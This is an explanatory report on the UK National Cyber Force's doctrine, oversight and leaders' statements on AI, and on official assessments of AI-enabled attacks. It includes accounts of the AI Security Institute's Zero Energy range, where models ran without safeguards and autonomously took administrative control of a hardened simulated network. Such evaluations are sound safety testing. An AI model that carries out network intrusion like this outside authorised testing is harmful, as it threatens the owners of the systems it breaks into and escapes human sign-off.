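# The UK National Cyber Force on artificial intelligence in cyber operations

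## The National Cyber Force and its published rules for operations

The National Cyber Force (NCF) is the British unit that carries out offensive cyber operations against hostile states, terrorists and serious criminals. Officials also call these cyber effects operations. The government's National Cyber Strategy of 2022 defines them as "adding, deleting or manipulating data on systems or networks" to cause a physical, virtual or cognitive effect (a cognitive effect is a change in what somebody believes or trusts). *New Thinking on UK Cyber Effects* (MacColl, De Angelis and colleagues, 2026) uses the same definition. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank, published this collection of essays with NCF funding. Defending British networks is a separate job, done by the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which is part of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence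 and cyber security agency.

Most of the National Cyber Force's (NCF's) work is secret, and British officials have said little in public about the role of artificial intelligence (AI) in that work. The NCF's general rules for operations are partly public. They appear in *Responsible Cyber Power in Practice*, its first public account of how it operates, published on 4 April 2023. Three years later, Riam Kim-Mcleod still called it the country's "landmark public guide" in RUSI's *Licence to Operate*. An AI tool would have to meet the same rules as any other tool, so it matters how specific those rules are.

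### Who runs the force

King's College London's *The ethics of offensive cyber* dates the start of NCF operations to April 2020, but Prime Minister Boris Johnson did not announce the force publicly until that November. It grew out of the National Offensive Cyber Programme. The UK government's announcement, *National Cyber Force Transforms country's cyber capabilities to protect UK*, gave examples of possible operations, such as interfering with a terrorist's mobile phone or protecting military aircraft from hostile weapons systems.

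The National Cyber Force draws its staff from four bodies. GCHQ brings global intelligence, and the Ministry of Defence (MOD) brings operational planning. The Secret Intelligence Service (MI6) contributes clandestine technology and skill in running human agents, and the MOD's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) supplies scientists. According to the force's *About us* page, it has a single commander, who reports to both the Director of GCHQ and the general who heads the MOD's Cyber & Specialist Operations Command.

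In the cabinet, the Foreign Secretary and the Defence Secretary are jointly accountable for the NCF. The BBC, in *UK's National Cyber Force comes out of the shadows*, reported a "long and difficult battle" between GCHQ and the MOD over authority, which ended with each minister having a role in signing off different types of operation. Dan Lomas, one of six experts contributing to RUSI's *Evaluating the National Cyber Force's 'Responsible Cyber Power in Practice'* (2023), asked what happens when the two ministers' interests clash, a question the NCF has not publicly answered.

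James Babbage, a GCHQ officer for nearly 30 years, was the first commander. The government avowed him (the British term for formally acknowledging an intelligence officer or an operation) in *National Cyber Force reveals how daily cyber operations protect the UK*, published the same day as the doctrine paper. Air Vice-Marshal Tim Neal-Hopes succeeded him in October 2023 and was, according to the UK government's *New Commander of the National Cyber Force appointed*, the first member of the armed forces in the post. A third commander took over in September 2026, according to The Record's *UK appoints new commander of National Cyber Force*. Officials had still not named that person on 16 November, when King Charles III opened the force's headquarters, Ribble House, near the Lancashire village of Samlesbury. *King Charles opens new HQ for National Cyber Force* (Martin, 2026) puts the government's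 commitment to the force at £5 billion up to 2030. The current commander of this large and growing organisation therefore has no attributed public statements on AI or any other subject.

The NCF sorts its operations into three categories:

- countering terrorists, criminals and states that use the internet to do harm across borders;
- countering threats to data and to the systems that hold it, alongside ordinary cyber security;
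- supporting British military operations and foreign policy.

The National Cyber Force has disclosed work that includes removing child sexual abuse material from public parts of the internet, disrupting state disinformation and protecting troops overseas. It does not identify any targets or describe any single operation from start to finish.

### Three principles and a theory of effect

The NCF says every operation follows three principles: it must be accountable, precise and calibrated. The paper explains each in only a few lines. An operation is accountable if the force conducts it legally and ethically, "in line with domestic and international law and our national values". This differs slightly from the everyday meaning of the word, and the paper discusses who answers to whom elsewhere. An operation is precise if planners use a deep understanding of the cyber environment to time and target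 it exactly. It is calibrated if they carefully assess its impact in context, including the risk of escalating a conflict, and respond quickly as conditions change.

The NCF treats proportionality as a result of meeting all three, and a serving official has since proposed that "proportionate" should replace "precise" altogether.

These principles govern how the NCF conducts an operation. The NCF says the purpose of an operation is to change how adversaries behave "by exploiting their reliance on digital technology". One of the paper's examples is a terrorist group that wants to publish extremist media. The simplest operation would stop the group from publishing. The NCF concedes that it may not be able to do this indefinitely, but it sees an advantage in disruption at key moments. A more ambitious operation would target the group's ability to communicate and its confidence in its equipment,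 perhaps together with an information operation to "sow distrust" among its members.

In explaining its doctrine of cognitive effect, the National Cyber Force says that making a system work badly over a period often achieves more than disabling it, because an adversary can sometimes replace a disabled system quickly. It also helps if the adversary never realises that anyone caused the fault.

Harknett, Fischerkeller and Goldman (2023), in *U.K. National Cyber Force, Responsible Cyber Power, and Cyber Persistence Theory*, welcomed the doctrine and summed it up as "friction", meaning doubt and complexity that slow an adversary down. They took the National Cyber Force's paper as support for their own theory of cyber conflict, and Goldman works as a strategist for the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command. Among RUSI's six experts, Rory Cormac thought the idea was familiar from Britain's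 Cold War covert operations, while Erica Lonergan objected that it rests on "untested and underspecified assumptions". She saw no demonstrated link between cyber capabilities, which are fragile and ambiguous, and the changes in behaviour that operators want.

Lonergan's objection is hard to dismiss, because the NCF partly concedes it by admitting that the effect of covert operations is often very hard to measure. Its staff can tell fairly easily that a machine has stopped working as intended, but they find it much harder to tell whether the adversary was any worse off. An AI tool would have the same problem, because calibration depends on knowing what an operation is doing to its target, and a faster tool does not make the target's state of mind easier to observe.

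### Where people approve an operation

The NCF describes its planning as a cycle of four stages. The terrorist group can illustrate them, though the details about the group here are hypothetical. The cycle starts from requirements that departments across government help to set and ministers endorse at national level.

In the "define" stage, planners set the campaign's objectives, the criteria for success and the resources, and identify the risks to delivery. They would have to decide, for instance, whether to delay one video or cause lasting disruption to the group's publishing arm. In the "develop" stage, they refine the intelligence and the technical capability, write the operational plan, align it with other plans, and assess and reduce the risks. Technical reconnaissance is part of this stage and continues during the operation. It might show that the group shares a server with a hospital.

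The "deliver" stage opens with the words "Finalise authorisations". The force deploys the capability only after that. In the last stage, assessment, staff measure the impact, review what they have learned and report.

The word "finalise" suggests that approval starts earlier, and the NCF does describe multiple approval stages, covering an operation's feasibility, plan, benefits and risks, before anyone can authorise it. Some proposals evidently fail, since the force says it learns from all of them and "not just those that are approved and delivered". The NCF does not publish who decides at each stage, which operations go up to a minister, or how much latitude an authorisation leaves to the operators. The latitude matters most for AI, because an AI agent, meaning a system that carries out a task over many steps and chooses its own actions, would exercise it directly.

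### Law, oversight and ethics

NCF operations must fall within GCHQ's statutory functions under the Intelligence Services Act 1994, even though much of the staff comes from defence. They also need warrants or authorisations, as appropriate, under that Act, the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 (which covers interception and state hacking, among other powers) and the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 (now chiefly covert surveillance and undercover sources). The law of armed conflict is also relevant during an armed conflict. The NCF describes warrants as a requirement for operations and mentions no separate legal approval for tools.

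How tightly this binds the force is debatable. The Elcano Royal Institute's 2021 analysis, *The National Cyber Force*, found "potentially sweeping powers" in the 1994 and 2016 Acts, at home as well as abroad. On international law, Pia Hüsch pointed out in the RUSI reactions that Britain holds a controversial view of sovereignty in cyberspace and counts fewer operations as violations than many other states do. The NCF's promise to obey international law therefore restricts it less than it would under those states' view.

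Ministers approve the NCF's activities, and three bodies outside the chain of command oversee those activities. The first is the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who reviews the use of the statutory powers. In a statement in Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 16th December 2025* (2025), a minister told Parliament that this oversight includes inspection and authorisation by judicial commissioners and covers more than 600 public authorities, including the intelligence services.

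The Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament (ISC) provides parliamentary scrutiny. Its *ISC Annual Report 2023–2025* (2025) describes the committee's remit as the policies, spending, administration and operations of MI5, MI6 and GCHQ, and the work of other bodies such as Defence Intelligence. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal, an independent court that hears complaints about covert powers, also has jurisdiction over the NCF.

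The NCF calls this arrangement "one of the strongest in the world", but outsiders have little means of checking that claim. Lomas observed in 2023 that the parliamentary committee had been quiet about the force. People who do not know that an operation has affected them are also unlikely to complain to the tribunal. Tim Stevens, another of the RUSI six, told a committee of the UK Parliament that evaluation is "very difficult" because observers do not always know which operations have taken place.

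Ethics is the least detailed part of the public account. The NCF says it builds a "strong ethical component" into planning, so that operations are the right thing to do as well as lawful, but it gives no case in which this changed a decision. In The Record's article *UK says its offensive cyber operations are 'accountable, precise, and calibrated'*, academics at the launch event called the paper a positive contribution but regretted that it gave no specific examples of operations or of the ethical component. Joe Devanny also asked for more detail on how the force puts its principles into practice. The Record made the same complaint when it returned to the paper in September 2026.

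The NCF says it keeps operations secret because acknowledging them "undermines the benefits of ambiguity" and could help adversaries build better defences. This is persuasive for individual operations, since the NCF's doctrine relies on adversaries being uncertain. It is a weaker reason for saying so little about ethical review, which the force could describe without revealing a target or a technique. But as Kim-Mcleod notes in RUSI's essay, many governments fear that openness would hold them to red lines, and an adversary who knew exactly what the NCF refuses to do could exploit those limits.

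### Control, sign-off and the absence of AI

Two passages in the doctrine paper are more directly relevant to AI than the three principles. In one, the NCF commits itself to capabilities that are "predictable and controllable, and where the risks are proportionate to the outcome required". It does not define "predictable" or "controllable". The meaning is fairly clear for conventional malware, because engineers can run the code on a copy of the target system and, if the copy is good, expect the same behaviour on the real one.

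An AI agent may take a different route each time but could still count as predictable if it had firm limits, such as a fixed list of machines it may touch and changes it may make to them. The wording also allows a stricter reading, under which operators must foresee every step and hardly any agent would qualify. The clause about proportionate risk perhaps favours the looser reading, because it presents risk as something to weigh against a result. Under either reading, the commitment covers the "design and use" of a capability, so good test results would not be enough without control during the operation.

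In the other passage, the NCF says that operations can take a long time to plan and then demand "rapid real-time decision making" once they begin. It says it has "clarity about where responsibility lies for sign off at any given point", and processes agile enough for a high tempo. This requires somebody to be responsible at every point, but it doesn't require somebody to approve every action. A commander could presumably sign off a class of actions in advance and answer for whatever an agent then did within it. That arrangement would be harder to maintain if the agent acted outside that class, or moved too fast for the responsible officer to notice and stop it.

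All of this is inference from general rules, because the paper does not discuss AI. The terms "artificial intelligence", "machine learning", "algorithm", "automation" and "autonomy" do not appear in it. Two passages on keeping pace with changing technology come closest to the subject.

The published rules apply to capabilities and operations of every kind, with no exception for AI. Their omission of AI is neither permission to use it nor a ban, and it is weak evidence about the NCF's practice. The NCF states that most of its framework must remain secret, so it may well have been using AI in 2023 and may have had internal rules on the subject.

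The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), which oversees the use of investigatory powers, has since listed the oversight of AI among the key issues of 2024 in its *Publication of Investigatory Powers Commissioner's 2024 Annual Report*. That listing concerns all the public authorities that hold these powers, and is not evidence of what the NCF itself does.

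## What leaders have said about AI in British operations

The doctrine paper leaves AI out, but several of the people who run the NCF and the organisations above it have talked about AI in public. The remarks found so far concern intelligence analysis, military targeting or the defence of networks, and none describes AI in an NCF operation. They also carry less authority than doctrine, because a director can voice an ambition in a speech without binding anybody to a procedure.

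### The NCF's own commanders

James Babbage gave his first interview as commander to The Economist for *Cyberwarfare is all in the mind, says Britain* (2023), published the same day as the doctrine paper. The article includes no comments from him about AI. The closest it comes is a mention of Russian deepfake videos, which is the magazine's own example of crude propaganda.

Some of Babbage's remarks would still restrict an AI tool, if the NCF keeps to them. He said that Russian psychological operations often work at "population scale", whereas British ones aim at decision-makers or fairly small groups. He also said "Our currency really is the truth", and that accuracy matters more as the audience grows. Language models make it easy to write tailored messages to millions of people, which a force that worked as Babbage described would have little use for. They also make it easy to write a convincing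 message to one enemy general, and his remark about truth offers less protection there because he tied the need for accuracy to the size of the audience.

The Economist also reported that the NCF was developing tools that could be used against many kinds of target. An AI agent would fit that description, but so would plenty of ordinary software. Two military lawyers within the force advised on the laws of war. If the NCF adopted an agent, it would have to decide whether such lawyers should assess the agent once or review every operation that used it.

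Air Vice-Marshal Tim Neal-Hopes, Babbage's successor, did not mention AI in the appointment statement that appears in ITPro's *UK’s National Cyber Force appoints first commander from military background*. He described the force as a tool of statecraft and spoke of "the responsible projection of cyber power". His foreword to the July 2026 collection by MacColl and colleagues refers to an accelerating digital world but also does not mention AI. The omission is more noticeable in 2026 than it was in 2023, but forewords are short and should not be read too closely for what they leave out.

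No remark by either man about AI in NCF operations has turned up in news coverage. Either may well have made one in a podcast, in evidence to Parliament or in an unreported conference talk.

### The military command

The NCF's commander reports to two people, and their remarks are the next best evidence. One of them heads Cyber & Specialist Operations Command, which brings together the Ministry of Defence's cyber and specialist forces. General Sir Jim Hockenhull was its first commander. While he was leading its predecessor, Strategic Command, he said in a Forces News interview, *UK must 'exploit' AI opportunities whilst remaining morally sound*, that AI was helping analysts to identify targets with more "pace and accuracy". This is intelligence work in support of targeting, and he didn't link it to cyber operations in that remark.

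Hockenhull (2025) said much more in *General Sir Jim Hockenhull's DSEI 2025 Keynote Speech*, given on 9 September 2025 at DSEI, a large arms fair. He said that drones, AI and autonomy were no longer emerging technologies: "They are in the fight today." His main example was the Digital Targeting Web, a project to connect the armed forces' fragmented targeting and command systems. Software that uses machine learning and AI is meant to combine intelligence with targeting data so that commanders can find a target, decide and act faster than an opponent. Hockenhull expected the project to transform British warfighting by 2030. He wanted decisions "much, much faster and at greater scale than ever before", and did not discuss who would approve a target the software suggested.

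The project comes from the 2025 Strategic Defence Review, the government's plan for the armed forces. Hockenhull said the Review gave his command five priorities, including the targeting web and a new Defence Cyber & Electromagnetic Force. He committed to setting up the force by November 2025. It would lead the protection of military networks, where defenders had caught more than 90,000 attempted intrusions by Russian-speaking actors in two years. He said it would be separate from the NCF, which "continues to deliver the Nation's offensive cyber mission". The Review commits the Ministry of Defence to AI in targeting and to a new cyber force, but Hockenhull did not connect either to AI in offensive cyber operations.

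Still, the targeting web could plausibly extend to the NCF, since supporting military operations is one of the NCF's jobs and Hockenhull wanted the web to link every element of the armed forces. Software that proposes a missile strike on a headquarters could presumably propose a cyber operation against the headquarters' communications instead. The push for faster decisions would then conflict with the NCF's multiple stages of approval. Hockenhull led the work on the targeting web and shared oversight of the NCF.

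His successor, General Sir Rob Magowan, appeared with GCHQ's director in the opening session of CYBERUK, the government's cyber security conference, in April 2026. According to Conference Intel's *Opening Plenary* (2026), an automated summary, they discussed offensive and defensive cyber capabilities. The summary mentions the Digital Targeting Web but quotes neither speaker on AI, and no remark by Magowan on the subject has turned up elsewhere. Knighton, the head of the armed forces, has said more about AI in defence generally. In *Chief of Defence Staff Speech at London Tech Week*, he announced a Rapid AI Delivery Task Force.

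### Plans for a national defence built on AI agents

Ministers and officials speak most freely about AI in cyber defence. In a commitment made at the same CYBERUK conference in Glasgow on 22 April, Security Minister Dan Jarvis said the government would need to build "national scale, AI powered cyber defence capabilities" (*Security Minister’s speech to CYBERUK 2026*, Jarvis 2026). These would protect the country's most critical networks by "autonomously identifying and addressing vulnerabilities" faster than people can.

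He argued that attackers already use AI to automate their work, and that "we cannot fight a machine-speed threat with human-speed bureaucracy". He did not think the state could secure critical infrastructure by buying finished products, so he asked the leading AI companies to develop the system jointly with the government. In the same speech he announced £90 million for cyber resilience, but he did not say how much the AI capability would cost.

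Five weeks later, on 27 May 2026, GCHQ's director, Anne Keast-Butler, described a GCHQ design in the agency's first Annual Lecture at Bletchley Park, its wartime home. She is the other person the NCF's commander reports to, and she remarked that heads of intelligence agencies rarely speak in public. The full text is in ThePrint's *Russia scaling up ‘hybrid activity’ against Europe, from seabed to cyberspace* (2026).

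Keast-Butler said warfare was becoming "increasingly data-driven, AI-enabled, and automated in conflicts from Ukraine to Iran". She was describing wars in general and did not say that British cyber operations had changed in the same way. She saw "a narrowing window" for Britain and its allies to stay ahead in technology and data, and called China a "tech superpower". She described AI as "an unstoppable force with great opportunity" but said it also had risks. In response to its growing autonomy, she said there was a duty "to harness and secure it for good".

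She also said that in the previous few months GCHQ had developed the blueprint for a national capability that would "hardwire cutting-edge agentic AI into machine speed cyber defence". According to Infosecurity Magazine's *GCHQ Chief Urges Action as AI Reshapes Cyber Threats*, AI agents would detect and flag threats to infrastructure, airlines and telecoms companies, and officials expected the system within five years. An Associated Press report in Newsday (2026) also put completion several years away.

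These descriptions differ in how much control they leave to people. An agent that flags a threat leaves the next step to a person, while one that addresses a vulnerability, as Jarvis proposed, changes the network, and a bad change could take down the service it was supposed to protect. The government may intend to start with flagging and move on to repairs, or to let agents make only some kinds of repair. Neither speaker explained which decisions people would still make.

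The plan is also a poor guide to what the NCF would let an agent do. A British company can let a defensive agent into its network, give it details of the systems there and restore a backup if something breaks. An offensive agent works in somebody else's network, usually with less information and without the owner's consent. The skills still overlap, since software that can find a flaw in a British power company's systems can probably find one in a foreign power company's. Jarvis cited a test in which Claude Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems. Neither he nor Keast-Butler discussed how such a model might help British offensive operations.

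### What the Bletchley Park pledge covers

Keast-Butler's lecture includes a promise to use AI "responsibly and ethically", but the wording doesn't support reading it as a promise about offensive cyber operations. It comes in the sentence after the blueprint, where she turned to another kind of work. She said GCHQ was "embedding frontier AI deeper into our operations – responsibly and ethically" for three purposes: to enhance algorithms, to translate foreign languages and to "find needles in haystacks" faster. These are tasks for an agency that sifts huge quantities of data for intelligence. Rowe's *GCHQ on cyber, AI* gives the pledge in the same words.

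CyberScoop, an American news site, put the defensive system and the pledge into one sentence, so a reader could take the pledge to apply to the planned AI agents. It also joined the "unstoppable force" remark to a passage about algorithms that people use as weapons below the threshold of war, although the two are several minutes of speech apart in ThePrint's text.

The pledge probably does not cover offensive operations. All three of Keast-Butler's examples involve processing information, and she did not mention AI when she discussed the NCF later in the lecture. A broader reading is possible, but it depends on the word "our" in "our operations". She counted the NCF's work among the things GCHQ does, describing it as a place "where we deliver high-impact cyber operations". If "our operations" means all of them, the pledge covers offensive ones too and implies that the NCF is already using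 frontier AI.

Her statement near the end that "Everything we do is legal, responsible and proportionate" does apply to the NCF, because "everything" must include the offensive operations that GCHQ's staff help to run. The assurance would also cover an operation that used AI, but it contains nothing specific to AI and adds little to what the law and the 2023 doctrine paper already require.

Keast-Butler did not define "ethically" or explain who checks that GCHQ acts ethically. She also did not say that a person must approve what an AI system does. GCHQ had published a paper on AI ethics in 2021, long before it was planning a national defence built on AI agents.

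Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, which also supplies staff to the NCF, has since been more direct about human control. On 5 December 2026 she told the Doha Forum, an international policy conference in Qatar, that the peril from AI "is real". ABC News' *British spy chief warns of AI peril and cyber disruption ahead* (2026) reports that she described MI6 as an early adopter of AI. She expected "imminent recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems help to build more capable successors, and wanted mechanisms to ensure that people can oversee and control AI. She also urged developers to keep humans involved in all key decisions.

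Metreweli was talking to AI companies and other governments about AI in general, so this is not a rule for British cyber operations. But it would be awkward for her service to help run operations to a looser standard than she asks of developers. Much would depend on what counts as a key decision. Launching an operation surely counts as one, but an agent's choice of which file to open next probably doesn't.

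### How much the Americans disclose

US Cyber Command is the closest American counterpart to the NCF, though it also defends military networks. It is much more open about its AI plans. At an industry conference in September 2024, one of its officials, Michael Clark, presented a plan of more than 100 activities. According to U.S. Cyber Command's *USCYBERCOM Unveils AI Roadmap for Cyber Operations* (2024), the aims included better analysis, larger-scale operations and more effective disruption of adversaries.

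The command created the post of chief AI officer in 2025. Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) reports that the first holder, Brigadier General Reid Novotny, was responsible for bringing AI into both offensive and defensive operations. Novotny said the command was testing commercial models and building infrastructure to let operators switch between them, potentially including non-US models. Ronzelle Green, a former head of research at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, has since replaced him.

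Matishak (2026), in *Cyber Command turns to veteran of intelligence agencies for top AI role*, reported that US Cyber Command requested $5 million for "AI for Cyber Operations" in fiscal 2026 and $138 million for fiscal 2027. That is nearly 28 times as much, but from a very low base, since Axios describes 2026 as the first year with dedicated AI funding. According to the budget documents, operators need AI to process large amounts of data, spot hostile activity and react faster than people could. Most of these uses sound defensive, so even the American figures reveal little about AI in attacks.

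Eubank, the head of US Army Cyber Command, told the TechNet Augusta conference that "humans are all responsible for risk", DefenseScoop reported. "We have not turned any agents loose to assume risk on their own behalf," he said, and he called the balance a "delicate dance" because agents move much faster than people. His remarks covered both attacking and defending networks. No British official responsible for the NCF appears to have made a comparable statement about offensive operations in a speech or interview.

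An American legislator or journalist can therefore ask a named officer why a published figure rose so sharply. The British public has only the overall funding commitment for the NCF, with no published share for AI and no named official in charge of AI. This difference in disclosure affects how well outsiders can hold each organisation to account.

Public spending figures don't show whether Britain or the United States is better at using AI in cyber operations. The American figures are budget requests, which don't show what the command bought or whether it worked. A new budget line can also include work that other lines used to fund. There is no British figure to compare, and the NCF could use AI tools that GCHQ or the Ministry of Defence paid for without that spending appearing under its own name.

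## Official assessments of adversaries who use AI

British officials speak far more openly about how adversaries might use AI than about their own use of it. The detailed statements found so far come from the NCSC, GCHQ's defensive arm, so they are not evidence of how the NCF works. But they do describe the NCF's adversaries, because the NCF tries to disrupt the same hostile states and criminals that the NCSC tries to keep out of British networks.

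Adversaries equipped with AI could make the NCF's job harder in at least two ways. If AI let a ransomware gang (one that locks a victim's files and demands payment) rebuild its servers in an hour instead of a week, an operation that took those servers down would disrupt the gang for much less time. And if AI let more groups mount serious attacks, the NCF would have more targets, each needing an operation that goes through the same stages of approval. However, a gang's reliance on AI tools may also help the NCF, whose doctrine of cognitive effect works through distrust, by giving the gang one more thing to distrust.

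### Forecasts to 2028

The NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, from autumn 2026, examines current trends and projects the threat to 2028. NCSC Assessment, the team behind it, draws on classified intelligence as well as industry, academic and open sources. Its judgements therefore carry more weight than a speech or a blog post, though outsiders can't check the classified evidence.

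The team expresses its judgements on a probability scale that British intelligence analysts share. The NCSC's previous assessment, from 2025, defines "almost certain" as 95% or more, "highly likely" as 80 to 90%, "likely" as 55 to 75% and "unlikely" as 25 to 35%.

Other NCSC publications from the same autumn use these terms. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), part of its annual review, judges that AI is unlikely to change hostile actors' aims but highly likely to increase the speed and scale at which they pursue them. Telecompaper's *NCSC highlights growing threat of AI-enabled cyber attacks* describes a similar judgement in the NCSC's "State of the Cyber Nation" report, where the agency expects AI to improve ransomware attacks, the exploitation of software flaws, and social engineering (tricking people into giving access).

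In its 2025 assessment, the NCSC judged that attackers were almost certainly already using AI to research victims, look for exploitable flaws, write deceptive messages, produce basic malware and sort through stolen data. It also thought AI tools were highly likely to spread to a wider range of states and other groups.

One of its judgements from 2025 was that fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks were unlikely before 2027 and that skilled people would have to stay involved. That judgement now looks weaker, because in November 2026 two AI models carried out such an attack on a simulated company network without human help. The forecast was about real attacks, so a simulation doesn't refute it, but the technical obstacle it relied on has largely gone.

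Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, has made the most specific prediction for 2028. He said in a June 2026 lecture that attackers would likely use AI by then to exploit known flaws in legacy technology at scale, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. Legacy technology is old equipment and software that organisations still depend on, often after the maker has stopped fixing it. This is a fairly modest claim about AI, because attackers already know about these flaws but have lacked the labour to exploit so many of them at once.

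On 3 November, Horne went further and warned that AI attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure were likely by 2028, as criminals and states including China and Russia used AI more (AsiaOne, *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks*, 2026). These could include ransomware attacks with AI-powered malware. He put much of the blame on years of underinvestment: "For decades we have collectively got away with tech on the cheap" (quoted in Constantin, *NCSC annual review*, 2026).

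Reports of this forecast differ in how certain they make it sound. AsiaOne wrote "will likely face" and Telecompaper wrote "could be hit", while the headline of the NCSC's *Cyber chief* announcement has Britain "facing" such attacks within two years and gives no probability. If Horne meant "likely" as the NCSC's own scale defines it, he was allowing a 25% to 45% chance that no such attack would happen by 2028.

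### The Zero Energy test

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests what advanced AI models can do. It tests their ability to attack networks using cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to break into and move through. On 1 December 2026 it published results from its hardest range so far, Zero Energy.

The Zero Energy range imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The institute had planted a weak route for models to find in earlier ranges. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that Zero Energy had no planted route and was meant to test whether a model could find its own way through a network that had undergone a security design review. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the American security company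 SpecterOps helped build the range and the NCSC helped review its architecture. The models' only objective was to gain administrative control over the research part of the network, and they received no instructions for doing so.

AISI tested three models from the American company OpenAI. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra beat the UK’s hardest AI hacking test* (2026) gives the results:

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
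|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

Most headlines cited GPT-6.2 Astra's best run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Some coverage also compared those five hours with the five months AISI spent building the range. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this compares building a test with passing it, not human attackers with AI ones.

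AISI's earlier results show the speed of improvement more clearly. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small and weakly defended network. By May, a newer version of the model had completed it in 6 of 10 attempts, and had also completed a second range, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. Zero Energy was harder than The Last Ones, though AISI can't say by how much, and two models solved it the first time AISI used it.

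The test left out a good deal. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) stresses that the models ran without the cyber safeguards that apply in public use. Zorz lists further limits:

- automated protection was running, but no security team was watching or responding;
- the network was small, with no cloud services and no real users;
- one standard Windows protection was off, and the software lacked the most recent updates;
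- a configuration error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended.

Most, but not all, of these made the task easier. The network had no users for the models to trick, for example, and the models might have done better with a larger budget or a person steering them. AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling". It didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker, which is probably the more common case at present.

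The lack of a security team is the most important limitation for the NCF because the NCF's doctrine emphasises faults that an adversary never traces to an attacker. Zero Energy shows that a model can get in, but not whether it can get in or stay there undetected.

The test also doesn't show which adversaries could do the same. Almost any of them could afford the $168 that each run cost. Getting such a model without its safeguards would be harder, and the obvious way is to use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify. In July, AISI reported that open-weight models trailed the leading models by less than the 6 to 10 months it had measured in 2025. Even if the 2025 lag applied here, an open-weight model could solve Zero Energy by about September 2027, which is within the period that the NCSC's forecasts cover. However, AISI cautioned that its finding couldn't be used to predict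 whether open-weight models would match the most recent jumps in ability.

The NCSC treated the result as urgent, and Peter Haigh set out the agency's response the same day in its *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. According to fromIT's *An AI model hacked a hardened test network*, the agency now considers risk analyses from 2025 or earlier likely to be out of date.

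### Why attackers may benefit first

A model that can break into networks can also help to secure them, but Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued in September 2026 that attackers gain more for now. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) gives his reasoning.

An attacker's software gets a clear signal of success when an exploit works or malware sends a message back to the attacker. Automated systems do well with that kind of feedback because they can detect a failure and try again. Defence often has no such signal. If nothing bad happens after a firewall change, the change may have stopped an attack, or there may not have been one.

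A failed attack usually does the attacker little harm, but a defender works on live systems, where a mistake such as a bad update can cut off staff or halt a business. Chismon thought some company boards would see little difference between an attack that took down their systems and a botched defence that did the same, "except that the board can’t shout at an attacker over the phone". He concluded that a person has to weigh each defensive action and take responsibility for it, which slows the defence down.

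Chismon's argument is strongest for defensive agents that make changes. It applies much less to finding flaws before release, when a software maker has time to test a repair and a machine can confirm that the flaw is real. Chismon recommended starting with low-risk uses such as summarising threat intelligence. His agency was working on Cyber Shield, the planned national defence built on AI agents, when he wrote, and he acknowledged that nobody had yet made autonomous defensive actions safe enough to deploy.

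Chismon's argument applies only partly to the NCF. The NCF is an attacker in the technical sense, and an AI agent trying to enter a terrorist group's server would get the clear signal he describes. But the NCF wants to change what the group believes and does, which it admits is very hard to measure. It must also keep harm proportionate and answer to ministers, so a failed or excessive operation has much more serious consequences for it than for a criminal. In these respects the NCF is closer to Chismon's defenders, and it can use AI less freely than attackers who don't care about collateral damage.

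### Warnings of change and evidence of attacks

On 22 June 2026 the heads of the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, issued a rare joint warning. They wrote in *The AI shift in cyber risk* that AI was "rapidly transforming cyber risk". According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's summary, *Five Eyes on AIs* (2026), they expected advanced models to increase the risk to businesses and governments over the coming months. They also reported that AI was already making intrusions more efficient. Martin describes the timescale as months rather than years for both offensive and defensive operations.

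Three months later, Martin reported that software makers had been issuing fixes at record rates, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in cyberattacks. AI may be finding many more flaws, and perhaps defenders are getting to them first. The warning itself could also have led to more fixes by making companies look harder for flaws.

It is unclear whether this still held in early December. No later count of attacks that would settle this has turned up, and the NCSC's main warnings since then rest on other kinds of evidence. Horne's warning in November was a forecast, and Haigh's in December followed from a laboratory result, which does not measure how criminals and states are using a model.

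Figures on real incidents would be the best evidence that adversaries use AI, but the available figures don't separate out the attacks that used it. Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months* reports Horne's count for January to May 2026 and his estimate that hostile states, including Russia, China and Iran, were behind three-quarters of the attacks on critical infrastructure over the past year. These figures show that capable adversaries are already attacking the systems he is worried about, but a single five-month total can't show whether attacks are increasing.

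Even good incident data would probably understate the use of AI. Victims count only the intrusions they notice, and a login with a stolen password looks the same in the records whether a person or a model entered it. The lack of an observed rise is therefore decent evidence against a sudden wave of destructive attacks between June and September, but much weaker evidence about espionage, where attackers try to stay hidden.

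### Better defence, or more offence?

These warnings come with defensive advice. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that, after the Zero Energy result, the NCSC told organisations to expose less to the internet and install fixes within hours. In November it wanted operators of critical infrastructure to use the available help and invest much more, according to Woollacott (2026) in *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*. The government is following similar advice itself. *When AI Leaves the Lab*, an official case study, describes work on applying the most advanced models safely to cyber defence across the public sector.

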